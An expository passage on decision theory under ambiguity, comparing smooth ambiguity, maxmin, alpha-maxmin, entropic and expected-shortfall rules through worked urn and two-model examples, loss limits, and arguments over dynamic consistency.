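Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can have opposite effects on a choice, as Klibanoff and colleagues show with an investor who splits a dollar between two assets. One pays $3 or $1 with known even odds. The other pays $2 or $1, but the investor has two equally weighted models, which put the chance of the higher payment at one-quarter and at three-quarters. The investor moves money into the second asset to diversify when it becomes more averse to risk, and back into the first when it becomes more averse to ambiguity. An observer who ignored ambiguity would therefore tend to underestimate how much this investor dislikes risk.

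Klibanoff and colleagues consider smooth ambiguity an advance on maxmin because it separates beliefs from attitudes, while maxmin represents both with a single set of models. Suppose an employer and a worker have the same information about how effort affects output, but the worker is more averse to ambiguity. An economist wants to know how this difference changes the best contract. With maxmin, the worker needs a larger set of models than the employer, but Klibanoff and colleagues knew of no result that identifies which larger set represents the same information and more caution. If the economist instead uses the set to represent information alone, everyone has the most extreme attitude possible, and the worker can't be more cautious than the employer. With smooth ambiguity, the economist gives both of them the same μ and makes the worker's φ more concave.

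Alpha-maxmin does allow different attitudes for the same set, but the agent still ignores the models between the best and the worst. Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate the cost with two acts and four models:

| Act | Expected utility under each of the four models |
|---|---|
| *f* | 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 |
| *g* | 1.6, 1.6, 3.4, 3.4 |

Across the models, *f* and *g* have the same lowest and highest expected utilities, so an alpha-maxmin agent is indifferent between them whatever its α. With equal weights on the models, their average expected utilities are also the same, so an averaging agent is indifferent too. But *g* is at one of the two extremes under every model and *f* is not, so an agent with the same weights and a strictly concave φ prefers *f*.

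How cleanly the rule separates beliefs from attitudes is disputed. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argues that the separation fails in a variant of Ellsberg's urn.

### Three assumptions behind the formula

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions about the agent's preferences.

- *Expected utility for lotteries.* When the probabilities are known, the agent maximises expected utility. Its choices among lotteries reveal u.
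- *Expected utility for bets on models.* The agent can also bet on which model is right, and it maximises expected utility there too. These choices reveal its weights μ and a second utility function, v, for prizes that depend on which model is right.
- *Consistency.* The agent ranks an act exactly as it ranks a particular bet on models. Under each model, this bet pays the sure amount that the agent finds as good as the act would be if that model were right.

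In the urn example, suppose u is proportional to money and the prize is $100. If the urn holds 30 black balls, the bet on black gives a one-third chance of $100, which is as good as a sure $33.33. Consistency requires the agent to value the bet on black like a ticket that pays nothing if *k* = 0, $33.33 if *k* = 30 and $66.67 if *k* = 60.

Let *c*(*m*) be the sure amount that is as good as the act *f* under model *m*. By consistency and expected utility for bets on models, the agent ranks acts by Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · v(*c*(*m*)). By expected utility for lotteries, u(*c*(*m*)) = E*ₘ*[u(*f*)]. Let φ be the function that converts u into v, so that v(*c*) = φ(u(*c*)) for every amount *c*. Then v(*c*(*m*)) = φ(E*ₘ*[u(*f*)]), so the agent ranks acts by Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · φ(E*ₘ*[u(*f*)]).

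φ is concave exactly when v is more concave than u, which means the agent is more averse to risk when the prize depends on which model is right than when it depends on a lottery. To treat φ as a lasting trait of the agent, Klibanoff and colleagues also assume that u and v stay the same when the agent's information changes.

Expected utility for bets on models is a demanding assumption, because nobody can settle a bet on "the right model" unless some event reveals it. For the urn, someone can count the balls. For other cases, Klibanoff and colleagues suggest a stand-in, such as the event that a certain expert turns out to be the best informed, or that a parameter has a certain value. A climate planner might have to wait decades for such an event. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula without bets on models. They start from preferences over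 ordinary acts and study the case where the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true model.

The assumption also rules out the kind of caution about the weights that could be represented by a set of possible weights. The agent has one definite μ, and all of its caution comes through φ. An agent without weights on the models therefore can't use this rule.

### From averaging to maxmin

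If φ is linear, the rule is the same as model averaging. A convex φ would describe an agent that likes disagreement among models.

The other limit is easiest to see with the exponential form used above,

φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*),

where θ > 0 is the caution parameter. Inverting φ gives the value of an act as

−(1/θ) · ln Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · E*ₘ*[u(*f*)]).

(Klibanoff and colleagues write α for θ, which has nothing to do with the α in alpha-maxmin. Others use θ for its reciprocal, so that a larger θ means less caution.)

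With one-third of the weight on each of 0, 30 and 60 black balls, the value of the bet on black falls as θ rises:

| θ | Value of the bet on black | Mean minus θ/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 27.0 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 17.1 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 5.5 | −30 |
| 1 | 1.1 | −270 |

As θ grows, the worst model dominates the sum. At θ = 0.2, the urn with no black balls contributes 1 before weighting, while the urn with 30 contributes 0.0025. The value therefore approaches the worst case, which is 0. Klibanoff and colleagues prove more generally that as the agent's caution increases without bound at every level of utility, its choices approach those of a maxmin agent whose set consists of the models with positive weight. A model with no weight has no influence at any θ, and one with very little weight dominates only at a much larger θ. If the urn with no black balls had a weight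 of one in a million, with the rest shared equally between the other two, the bet would still be worth 13.8 at θ = 1.

The exponential form has a second description, which makes the path from averaging to maxmin more intuitive. Imagine that an opponent may replace the agent's weights μ with any other weights ν, but has to pay for moving them. The agent's value is then

min over ν of [ Σ*ₘ* ν(*m*) · E*ₘ*[u(*f*)] + (1/θ) · Σ*ₘ* ν(*m*) · ln(ν(*m*)/μ(*m*)) ].

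The last sum is the *relative entropy* of ν with respect to μ. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. For the bet on black at θ = 0.05, the worst weights are 79% on no black balls, 17% on 30 and 4% on 60. Under those weights the bet is worth 7.6, and the penalty for moving the weights adds 9.5, for a total of 17.1. When θ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the opponent leaves the weights unchanged, and the agent averages over the models. When θ is very large, the penalty is close to zero, and the opponent puts all the weight on the worst model. The opponent can't move weight to a model that has none, because the penalty would be infinite.

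Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, studies an agent that doubts both its weights on the models and the models themselves. One penalty applies to changing the weights and another to changing the probabilities inside a model. The smooth ambiguity rule is the special case in which the agent doesn't doubt the individual models. Hashidate proves that the two penalties combine into a single one exactly when they are equal. With equal penalties, the agent's choices depend only on the average of its models, so with symmetric weights it is indifferent between red and black. To reproduce Ellsberg's pattern with symmetric weights, the agent has to doubt its weights more than its models.

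### The mean-variance approximation

When the models roughly agree about an act, or θ is small, the value is close to

(average expected utility) − (θ/2) · (variance of expected utility across models).

The variance here is the μ-weighted variance of the models' expected utilities. It excludes uncertainty about the outcome within each model, which u already accounts for. For the bet on black, the average is 30 and the variance is 600, so at θ = 0.01 the approximation gives 30 − 0.005 × 600 = 27, almost exactly the true value.

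Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as Ambiguity*, derived this kind of approximation for the smooth model in general. It is a counterpart of the Arrow–Pratt formula, which approximates the value of a gamble by its mean minus a multiple of its variance. For a φ that isn't exponential, −φ″/φ′, evaluated at the average, replaces θ. They used the approximation to build a portfolio model with separate penalties for risk and ambiguity.

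The variance formula shows why the rule is called smooth. If the agent can take a tenth of the bet on black, the average falls to 3 and the variance falls to 6, a hundredth of the full bet's variance. At θ = 0.05 the small bet is worth 2.85, a discount of 5% from its average, compared with 43% for the full bet. An agent that follows this rule therefore behaves almost like an averaging agent when little is at stake. A maxmin agent values the bet at 0 at any size, a discount of 100%. Its value has a kink where a different model becomes the worst one, which makes the agent cautious even about tiny stakes.

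The approximation fails when models disagree a lot. At θ = 0.2 it gives the bet on black a value of −30, although the bet is worth at least 0 under every model. It can even reject a proposal that never does harm. Suppose a proposal gains nothing under a model with weight 0.99 and gains *G* under a model with weight 0.01. Its average is 0.01*G* and its variance is 0.0099*G*², so the approximate value is negative once *G* exceeds about 2/θ. The exact rule never rejects such a proposal, because φ is increasing and the proposal is at least as good as the status quo under both models. An agent that evaluates acts with a small chance of an extreme outcome should therefore use the exact formula.

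### Exponential, logarithmic and power forms

Under the exponential form, the agent is equally cautious at every level of utility. Adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of every act leaves the ranking unchanged, because exp(−θ(*x* + *c*)) is exp(−θ*x*) times a constant. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential functions have this property.

The main alternatives are the logarithm, φ(*x*) = ln *x*, and the power form,

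φ(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

with γ above 0 and different from 1. The logarithm corresponds to γ = 1. The measure of caution, −φ″(*x*)/φ′(*x*), is θ for the exponential form and γ/*x* for the other two, so under those two the agent becomes less cautious as it becomes better off. Here is what the bet on black adds to the agent's utility, in terms of a sure gain, if the agent starts with a utility of 0, 10 or 100:

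| Starting utility | Exponential, θ = 0.05 | Square root (γ = 1/2) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

Neither of these forms works for negative utility, and this floor at zero matters most when γ is 1 or more, because φ then goes to minus infinity as *x* approaches zero. In that case, an act whose expected utility is zero under even one model with positive weight, however small, ranks as low as an act can, and the agent rejects it. This is why the bet on black is worth nothing in the first row. The square root is finite at zero, so an agent that uses it will accept such an act if the other models are favorable enough.

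With declining caution, an unrelated prize can change an agent's choice between two bets. Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate this with a logarithmic agent that can bet on a state with a known probability of 18%, or on a state whose probability is either 10% or 30%, with equal weights (20% on average). It chooses the known 18%. The agent then learns that, whichever bet it takes, it will also receive a prize of 100 in a third state with a known probability of one-half. It now chooses the ambiguous bet, because its expected utility is about 50 and an uncertainty of this size no longer worries it much. An exponential agent would ignore the extra prize.

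### Why theta depends on the units of utility

An agent that gives winning a utility of 90 and losing 0 makes the same choices among lotteries as one that uses 1 and 0. But the exponential form multiplies θ by a utility, so θ has to change with the scale to keep the product the same. Klibanoff and colleagues state the general rule that an agent that replaces u with *a*u + *b* has to replace φ with a function that takes the same value at *ax* + *b* as φ did at *x*. For the exponential form, this means dividing θ by *a*. In the urn example, θ = 0.05 on the 0-to-90 scale becomes θ = 4.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An agent that kept θ = 0.05 on the new scale would value the bet on black at 0.33 and behave almost exactly like an averaging agent.

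Calling a value of θ large or small is therefore meaningless without giving the scale of utility. In another of Klibanoff and colleagues' examples, an investor divides a dollar between a safe asset and an ambiguous one. Raising θ from 0 to 2 increases the safe share only from 13% to 16%, and even at θ = 200 the share is only 68%. The effect is this small because utility runs from about −0.135 to −0.018 over the ambiguous asset's payoffs, and the two models' expected utilities for that asset differ by only about 0.06.

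With the logarithmic and power forms, by contrast, multiplying all utilities by a positive constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, but moving the zero point does, because zero is the floor. An agent that uses these forms has to decide which outcome is bad enough to count as zero.

One way to set θ is to ask the agent a question about a choice it understands. Suppose an urn holds either no winning balls or 90 winning balls, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of one-half. How many winning balls would a second urn of 90, with a known composition, need for the agent to find the two equally good? An averaging agent says 45. If the answer is 30, θ solves

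(1 + exp(−90θ))/2 = exp(−30θ),

which gives θ ≈ 0.016 when a win is worth 90, or 1.44 when it is worth 1. Any loss limit that the agent calculates from θ is in the same units.

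## How much can an accepted act lose under one model when models are weighted?

Under the smooth ambiguity rule, the answer depends on the model's weight and on the shape of φ. The exponential form, φ(*x*) = −exp(−θ*x*), gives the simplest limit. Suppose the status quo is worth 0 under every model, and write *g*(*m*) for an act's gain under model *m*. The agent accepts the act if the average of φ is at least φ(0) = −1, which means

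Σ*ₘ* μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · *g*(*m*)) ≤ 1.

Every term in the sum is positive, so no single term can exceed 1. If a model has weight *w* and the act loses *L* under it, its term is *w* · exp(θ*L*). The loss limit for that model is therefore

*L* ≤ ln(1/*w*)/θ.

The same limit holds if the status quo has any other value that is the same under every model, because adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change an exponential agent's choices.

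In the inequality, the terms for all models must sum to at most 1. A loss of *L* under a model of weight *w* adds *w* · exp(θ*L*) to the sum, and gains under other models add very little. At θ = 1, a loss of 4 under a model of weight 0.01 adds 0.55. The agent can accept an act with one such loss, but two bring the sum above 1, so it refuses any act that loses 4 under two such models, however much the act gains under the others.

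### The limit in the two-model example

In the two-model example, a proposal gains 1 under model A, which has weight 0.99, and loses *L* under model B, which has weight 0.01. The agent accepts if 0.99 · exp(−θ) + 0.01 · exp(θ*L*) ≤ 1, so the largest acceptable loss is

*L* = ln[(1 − 0.99 · exp(−θ))/0.01]/θ.

| Rule | Largest acceptable loss under B if the gain under A is 1 | If the gain under A is 1,000 | ln(1/*w*)/θ |
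|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 23.4 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Exponential, θ = 1 | 4.15 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Exponential, θ = 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Averaging | 99 | 99,000 | none |

An averaging agent accepts losses under B of up to (1 − *w*)/*w* times the best gain under A, so a larger gain always justifies a larger loss. The exponential agent's limit levels off because φ never goes above 0. Even an infinite gain under A only reduces A's term in the sum to zero, which leaves the whole budget for B's term without enlarging it.

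This also limits the effect of the far-fetched model C, whose predicted gain of 1,000,000 makes an alpha-maxmin agent accept almost any loss under B. Moving a weight of one in a million from A to C raises an averaging agent's largest acceptable loss under B from 99 to 199. At θ = 1, it raises the exponential agent's limit of 4.15 by less than a millionth.

The limit increases slowly as B's weight falls. If B has a weight of one in a million, the agent with θ = 1 accepts losses up to 13.4, compared with 999,999 under averaging. Each further tenfold cut in the weight raises the limit by about 2.3/θ. An averaging agent accepts a loss of 99 when B's weight is 0.01, but the agent with θ = 1 accepts it only when B's weight is below about 6 in 10⁴⁴.

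Errors in small weights therefore do much less harm. Suppose the agent accepts a proposal that loses 13.4 under B because it gives B a weight of one in a million. The proposal's average gain is positive unless B's correct weight is above about 7%, so the agent could have underestimated that weight by a factor of almost 70,000.

However, the limit applies no matter how much the proposal gains under other models. At θ = 1, the agent refuses any proposal that loses 5 under a model of weight 0.01, even if it gains a billion under the models with the other 99% of the weight. The exponential form with this θ is therefore unsuitable for an agent that would accept that loss for a large enough gain.

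The exponential agent never accepts an act with a negative average gain, because φ is concave, but an alpha-maxmin agent sometimes does, because it ignores the weights.

### Groups of models

A limit for each model separately would be weak protection if an act could lose a little less than the limit under a hundred models at once. The budget rules this out. Suppose an act loses *t* or more under a group of models with total weight *W*. Together these models use up at least *W* · exp(θ*t*) of the budget, so

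*W* ≤ exp(−θ*t*).

At θ = 1, the models under which an accepted act loses 1 or more have a total weight of at most 37%. The limit is 5% for losses of 3 or more and 0.005% for losses of 10 or more. These limits follow from the argument behind Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on the probability of extreme outcomes. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) also treats θ as something to choose, and looks for the policy and exponent that optimise the Chernoff bound.

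The bound restricts small losses very little. At θ = 1, an agent accepts an act that loses 0.1 under models with 90% of the weight and gains 3 under the rest, because 0.9 · exp(0.1) + 0.1 · exp(−3) is just below 1. This choice is reasonable because the act gains 0.21 on average, but it shows that an agent can accept an act that does harm under most models.

A similar limit applies to the average loss over a group of models. Because the exponential function is convex, a group with total weight *W* and average loss *t* contributes at least *W* · exp(θ*t*) to a total that can't exceed 1, so its average loss is at most ln(1/*W*)/θ. For a hundred models with a weight of 0.001 each and θ = 1, the loss under any one model can be as high as 6.9, but the average loss over all of them can be at most 2.3.

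### What it costs to change the weights

An exponential agent behaves as if an opponent could replace its weights μ with other weights ν, at a charge of 1/θ times the relative entropy of ν with respect to μ. This equivalence is the Donsker–Varadhan identity. Hashidate gives a short proof. Write D(ν, μ) for the relative entropy, *V* for the act's value under the smooth rule, and ν* for the weights that are proportional to μ(*m*) · exp(−θ · *g*(*m*)). Substituting the definitions shows that, for any ν,

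Σ*ₘ* ν(*m*) · *g*(*m*) + D(ν, μ)/θ = *V* + D(ν, ν*)/θ.

The last term reaches its minimum of zero when ν = ν*, so the opponent does best by choosing ν*, and the left-hand side then equals *V*. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) credits a 2011 paper by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors with establishing this interpretation of the smooth rule.

If the agent accepts the act, *V* is at least 0, and so for every ν

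Σ*ₘ* ν(*m*) · *g*(*m*) ≥ −D(ν, μ)/θ.

The loss limit is the special case in which the opponent moves all the weight to one model, so that the agent acts as if that model were certainly true. If the model has weight *w*, this move has a relative entropy of ln(1/*w*), and the penalty for it is ln(1/*w*)/θ. A very unlikely model can still lead the agent to refuse, but only when the loss under it is large enough to outweigh the penalty for shifting weight to it.

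The worst weights shift toward a model as the loss under it grows. At θ = 1 in the two-model example, B's actual weight is 1%. When the loss under B is 0.1, the agent acts as if that weight were 2.9%, and at the largest acceptable loss, 4.15, as if it were 64%. With B at 64%, the proposal loses 2.28 on average, and the penalty for departing from the actual weights is also 2.28, so the agent is indifferent. An alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.9 treats B as 90% likely for both losses.

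The inequality also limits the damage from wrong weights. Suppose the agent gives B a weight of 0.01 when the right weight is 0.1. The relative entropy of the right weights with respect to the agent's is 0.1 · ln 10 + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.144, so at θ = 1 no accepted act can lose more than 0.144 on average under the right weights. An averaging agent with the same wrong weights would accept an act that loses 99 under B and gains 1 otherwise, which loses 9 on average under the right weights.

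### Setting θ from a target

An agent can choose the loss it is willing to accept and work back to θ. To keep the loss at or below *T* for every model of weight *w* or more, it needs

θ ≥ ln(1/*w*)/*T*.

Capping an accepted act's loss at 0.5 under every model of weight 0.01 or more requires θ to be at least ln(100)/0.5 = 9.21. With this θ, the models under which an accepted act loses 0.5 or more also have a total weight of at most 1%.

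| Smallest weight the cap covers | θ for a cap of 0.5 | θ for a cap of 1 | θ for a cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 9.21 | 4.61 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 13.8 | 6.91 | 1.38 |
| one in a million | 27.6 | 13.8 | 2.76 |

Extending a cap on losses from models of weight one in a hundred to models of weight one in a million only requires tripling θ. The cap, like θ, depends on the units of utility.

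A single θ sets the loss limits for models of every weight, so the agent can't choose those limits separately. A θ of 9.21 caps losses at 0.5 under a model of weight 0.01, but it makes the agent very cautious about models with more weight. Under a model of weight one-half, the cap is ln(2)/9.21, or about 0.075. The agent would therefore refuse a proposal that gains 1,000 under one of two equally likely models and loses 0.08 under the other.

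Raising θ can only remove acts from the acceptable set. Klibanoff and colleagues define agent 1 as more averse to ambiguity than agent 2 if agent 2 accepts every act that agent 1 accepts over a sure outcome. They prove that, when the agents have the same utilities and weights, this holds exactly when agent 1's φ is an increasing concave transformation of agent 2's. Exponential functions satisfy this condition whenever agent 1 has the higher θ. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) has a matching result, in which a smaller penalty on the opponent for departing from the reference probabilities goes with more aversion to uncertainty.

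Economists also set the parameter statistically. As Hashidate notes, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use detection-error probabilities, which measure how often someone with limited data would confuse the reference distribution with the worst-case one. This helps the agent decide which departures are plausible enough to worry about. It ignores how large a loss the agent can bear, so the resulting loss limit still needs a separate check.

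### Where the limit fails

The limit applies to a single model only if that model has positive weight. Agents often spread their weight continuously, and then no single model has positive weight. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* does this with a Dirichlet process, a Bayesian method for spreading weight over families of distributions.

Take a coin whose chance of heads, *p*, could be anything from 0 to 1, with the weight spread evenly. An act gains *a* on heads and loses *L* on tails. Its expected gain is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the worst model is *p* = 0, under which it loses *L* for certain. Averaging exp(−θ · gain) over all values of *p* gives the condition

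exp(θ*L*) · (1 − exp(−θ(*a* + *L*)))/(θ(*a* + *L*)) ≤ 1.

For any *L*, the agent will accept the act if *a* is large enough. But at θ = 1, the agent accepts a loss of 10 under *p* = 0 only if the gain on heads is at least about 22,016, and a loss of 20 only if the gain is at least about 485 million. An averaging agent would require gains of only 10 and 20.

The limits on a group's average loss still hold with continuous weights. The models with *p* below 0.01 have a total weight of 0.01, so at θ = 1 the average loss over them can't exceed 4.61. An agent that cares about one particular model, such as the one in which the coin always lands tails, can give it a positive weight of its own and spread the rest over the other models.

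The rule doesn't limit the loss under a model with zero weight, because that loss doesn't enter the sum. If the agent rounds B's weight down from one in a million to zero, the largest acceptable loss under B rises from 13.4 to infinity. The agent can avoid this by giving every model it can describe a minimum weight. If that minimum is one in a million and θ = 1, no accepted act loses more than 13.8 under any of those models.

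A minimum weight doesn't cover models that the agent hasn't thought of. The two-penalty criterion that Hashidate studies covers some of them, because it also lets the opponent change the probabilities inside a model. Hansen and Sargent introduced this structure in 2007, and Cerreia-Vioglio and co-authors gave the criterion an axiomatic basis in 2026. Let θ be the caution parameter for the weights and κ the one for the models. Hashidate proves that the agent's value is the minimum over both kinds of change together. An accepted act can therefore lose at most

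ln(1/*w*)/θ + D(*p*, *m*)/κ

under an unlisted model *p*, where *m* is any listed model and *w* is its weight. Suppose a listed model with weight one-half gives an accident a probability of 1%, and an unlisted one gives it 10%. The relative entropy is 0.144, so with θ = 1 and κ = 0.5 the limit for the unlisted model is 0.69 + 0.29 = 0.98.

This limit is useful only if the unlisted model resembles a listed one. It is infinite if the unlisted model gives positive probability to an event that every listed model rules out. The agent also becomes more averse to ordinary chance within each model, which it may not want.

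### A floor on utility

A different φ can put an absolute limit on losses. Suppose the agent treats a loss of 10 as ruin and uses φ(*x*) = ln(*x* + 10). This moves the logarithm's floor from 0 to −10, so the agent never accepts an act whose expected loss reaches 10 under any model with a separate positive weight, however small that weight is. In the two-model example it accepts when

0.99 · ln 11 + 0.01 · ln(10 − *L*) ≥ ln 10,

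and the largest acceptable loss is 9.9992. The agent rules out ruin under B but allows a loss within a thousandth of it, for a gain of 1. If B's weight is one in a million, the acceptable loss differs from 10 by less than 10⁻⁴¹⁰⁰⁰.

The logarithm behaves this way because it falls very slowly toward minus infinity and is unbounded above. Near the status quo, this agent is about as cautious as an exponential agent with θ = 0.1, which accepts losses up to 23.4. The floor rules out the worst of those losses, but the logarithmic agent can still accept nearly any loss that stays above the floor.

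A power form with a ceiling gives a real margin. With φ(*x*) = −1/(*x* + 10), the condition is 0.99/11 + 0.01/(10 − *L*) ≤ 1/10, and the largest acceptable loss is exactly 9. Even an infinite gain under A would raise it only to 9.9. In general, if the floor is at −*F* and φ(*x*) = −(*x* + *F*)^(1−γ) with γ above 1, an accepted act loses at most

*F* · (1 − *w*^(1/(γ−1)))

under a model of weight *w*. With γ = 5, a floor at −10 and a weight of 0.01, this is 6.8. As the weight goes to zero the limit approaches *F* and goes no further, which is an advantage over the exponential form.

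Continuous weights also weaken the floor. In the coin example, the logarithmic agent accepts an act that loses the full 10 on tails if the gain on heads is at least 17.2. The act's expected value is at the floor under the model *p* = 0 but slightly above it under nearby models, and the average of the logarithm is finite. An agent that uses −1/(*x* + 10) refuses the act however large the gain, because its average is minus infinity.

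### Averaging over the worst models

An agent can also sort the models from worst to best for each act and average only over the worst 5%, counted by weight. Finance uses the same calculation for outcomes, where it goes by the names expected shortfall and conditional value-at-risk. In the two-model example, the worst 5% consists of B, with weight 0.01, and a slice of A with weight 0.04. The agent accepts when

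(0.04 · 1 − 0.01 · *L*)/0.05 ≥ 0,

so *L* can be at most 4. If a model has a weight of 0.05 or more and an act has a negative gain under it, the worst 5% can't include any model with a higher gain, and the average is negative. Every model of weight 0.05 or more therefore has a strict veto.

Below that threshold, the protection resembles that of averaging. The agent treats B as having 20 times its actual weight, so the loss limit is (0.05 − *w*)/*w* times the best gain. At *w* = 0.01, a gain of 1,000 under A raises the acceptable loss to 4,000. If B's weight falls to one in a million, a gain of 1 justifies a loss of 49,999. At that weight, this agent is only 20 times stricter than an averaging agent, while an exponential agent with θ = 1 is about 75,000 times stricter than averaging.

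Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, develop a general way to turn weights on models into a set of models, which includes the worst-5% average as a special case. They start from any function *h* that is concave, continuous and increasing, with *h*(0) = 0 and *h*(1) = 1. The agent considers every reweighting that gives each group of models a total weight of at most *h*(*W*), where *W* is the group's original weight. Each reweighting produces one averaged model, and the agent judges an act by the worst of these averages. For the worst 5%, *h*(*W*) is 20*W* or 1, whichever is smaller, so the opponent can multiply any group's weight by up to 20 without penalty. The exponential agent's opponent can multiply weights by any factor but incurs a penalty for every change.

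In Van Oosten and Wang's example, the agent spreads its weight evenly over the probability of one of two states. The 5% rule then gives the set of probabilities from 0.025 to 0.975. If the agent uses this set for the coin, it judges an act as if heads had a probability of 0.025, and accepts a loss on tails of up to 1/39 of the gain on heads. For a gain of 22,016, it would accept a loss of about 565, while the exponential agent with θ = 1 would accept a loss of 10.

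They call the construction an ambiguity iron and require four things of it:

- If all the weight is on one model, the set contains only that model.
- An agent that is neutral about ambiguity uses only the weighted average of the models.
- A more cautious attitude gives a larger set.
- Weights that are more spread out around the same average also give a larger set.

The smooth rule has the corresponding properties when the agent judges known risks by expected utility. Van Oosten and Wang built the alternative for agents that judge them differently, such as banks whose regulators require expected shortfall. If a bank calculated the expected shortfall under each model and averaged the results, the average would fall as the bank's weights on the models became more spread out. The bank could then reduce its capital requirement by claiming to be less sure which model was right. Taking the worst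 case over the set removes this incentive.

When there are too many models to list, the agent can estimate the act's value by drawing models at random according to its weights, computing the act's expected utility under each, and sorting the results. For the worst-5% rule with 1,000 draws, it averages the lowest 50.

A related but stricter rule combines the 5% threshold with relative entropy. The agent takes the worst case over all weights ν with D(ν, μ) ≤ ln 20, which economists call *entropic value-at-risk*. Moving all the weight to a model of weight 0.05 gives a relative entropy of exactly ln 20, so the same models have a strict veto as before. In the two-model example, the opponent can raise B's weight to 77%, so the largest acceptable loss is 0.30. According to *RASR* (2022), entropic value-at-risk is the tightest lower bound that Chernoff's inequality gives for the worst-fraction average,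 so it is never higher than that average. Ordinary value-at-risk is never lower than either. In the example, it depends only on the model at the 5% cutoff, which is A, so the agent would accept any loss under B.

### The rules side by side

For each rule, the table gives the largest loss under B that an agent accepts. The status quo is worth 0, and the weighted rules give B a weight of 0.01 except in the last column. The row with a cap of 0.5 is Hodges and Lehmann's original rule, and the half-and-half row is its weighted form.

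| Rule | Gain of 1 under A | Gain of 1,000 under A | Gain of 1 under A, weight of B one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or maxmin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.9 | 0.11 | 111 | 0.11 |
| Entropic value-at-risk, 5% | 0.30 | 303 | 2.87 |
| Best average, losses capped at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exponential, θ = 9.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Exponential, θ = 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.76 |
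| Half average, half worst case | 0.98 | 980 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% of models | 4 | 4,000 | 49,999 |
| Exponential, θ = 1 | 4.15 | 4.61 | 13.4 |
| φ(*x*) = −1/(*x* + 10) | 9 | 9.90 | 9.9999 |
| φ(*x*) = ln(*x* + 10) | 9.9992 | just under 10 | just under 10 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.1 | 23.4 | 46.1 | 115 |
| Averaging | 99 | 99,000 | 999,999 |

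## If the agent can weight the models, why not simply average them?

Both averaging and the smooth rule need weights on the models. An advocate of averaging can ask why an agent who has assigned those weights would then refuse an act with a huge average gain, as an exponential agent sometimes does.

### The sure-thing principle

The classic argument for averaging rests on Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two acts pay the same when some event happens, that payoff should not affect the choice between them. In Ellsberg's urn, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. The bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" differ from the first pair only in that both pay $100 if the ball is yellow, so an agent that prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Most of Ellsberg's subjects violated the principle, and so do a maxmin agent and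 an exponential agent with symmetric weights.

The principle matters most for agents that choose in stages. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains that it is equivalent to two properties together, provided the agent judges a plan only by its outcome in each state. Under *consequentialism*, the agent's choice at any point depends only on which states are still possible and the outcomes in them. Under *dynamic consistency*, the agent later carries out the plan it judged best at the start. An averaging agent that updates by Bayes' rule has both properties. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must violate at least one of them in some situations.

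### Sunk costs and unwanted information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone has explained its implications. They expect an ambiguity-averse agent to be embarrassed by the choice once it is explained, and so to fail the test.

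Al-Najjar and Weinstein's first example concerns sunk costs, and *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of their paper, works it out in numbers. In a version with Ellsberg's urn, where a win is worth 90, a maxmin agent can pay a fee to receive 90 if the ball is yellow. The agent then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or on black.

| Plan | Worst case if the fee is 27 | Worst case if the fee is 36 |
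|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on black | 33 | 24 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 3 | −6 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 30 | 30 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 0 | 0 |

An agent that sticks to its best plan pays the lower fee and later bets on black, but it refuses the higher fee and later bets on red. When it places the bet, the urn, its information and the possible prizes are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether it has already paid the fee.

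The second example concerns free information. Suppose the agent bets on red or black, and wins 90 if the ball is either that colour or yellow. Without further news it bets on black, because "black or yellow" is worth 60 and "red or yellow" only 30. Now suppose it first learns whether the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3 and the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, so the agent would bet on red, which has the better worst case. Seen from the start, that amounts to holding "red or yellow", so an agent that foresees this would give up as much as 30 to avoid hearing the news.

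The smooth rule leads to the same behaviour. Suppose the exponential agent with θ = 0.05 gives equal weight to 0, 30 and 60 black balls. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, it values the bet on red at 38.1 and the bet on black at 29.7, so it would choose red and end up with "red or yellow". Beforehand, it valued "red or yellow" at 47.1 and "black or yellow" at 60, so it would pay up to 12.9 to stay uninformed. An averaging agent never pays to avoid free information, because it can always ignore it.

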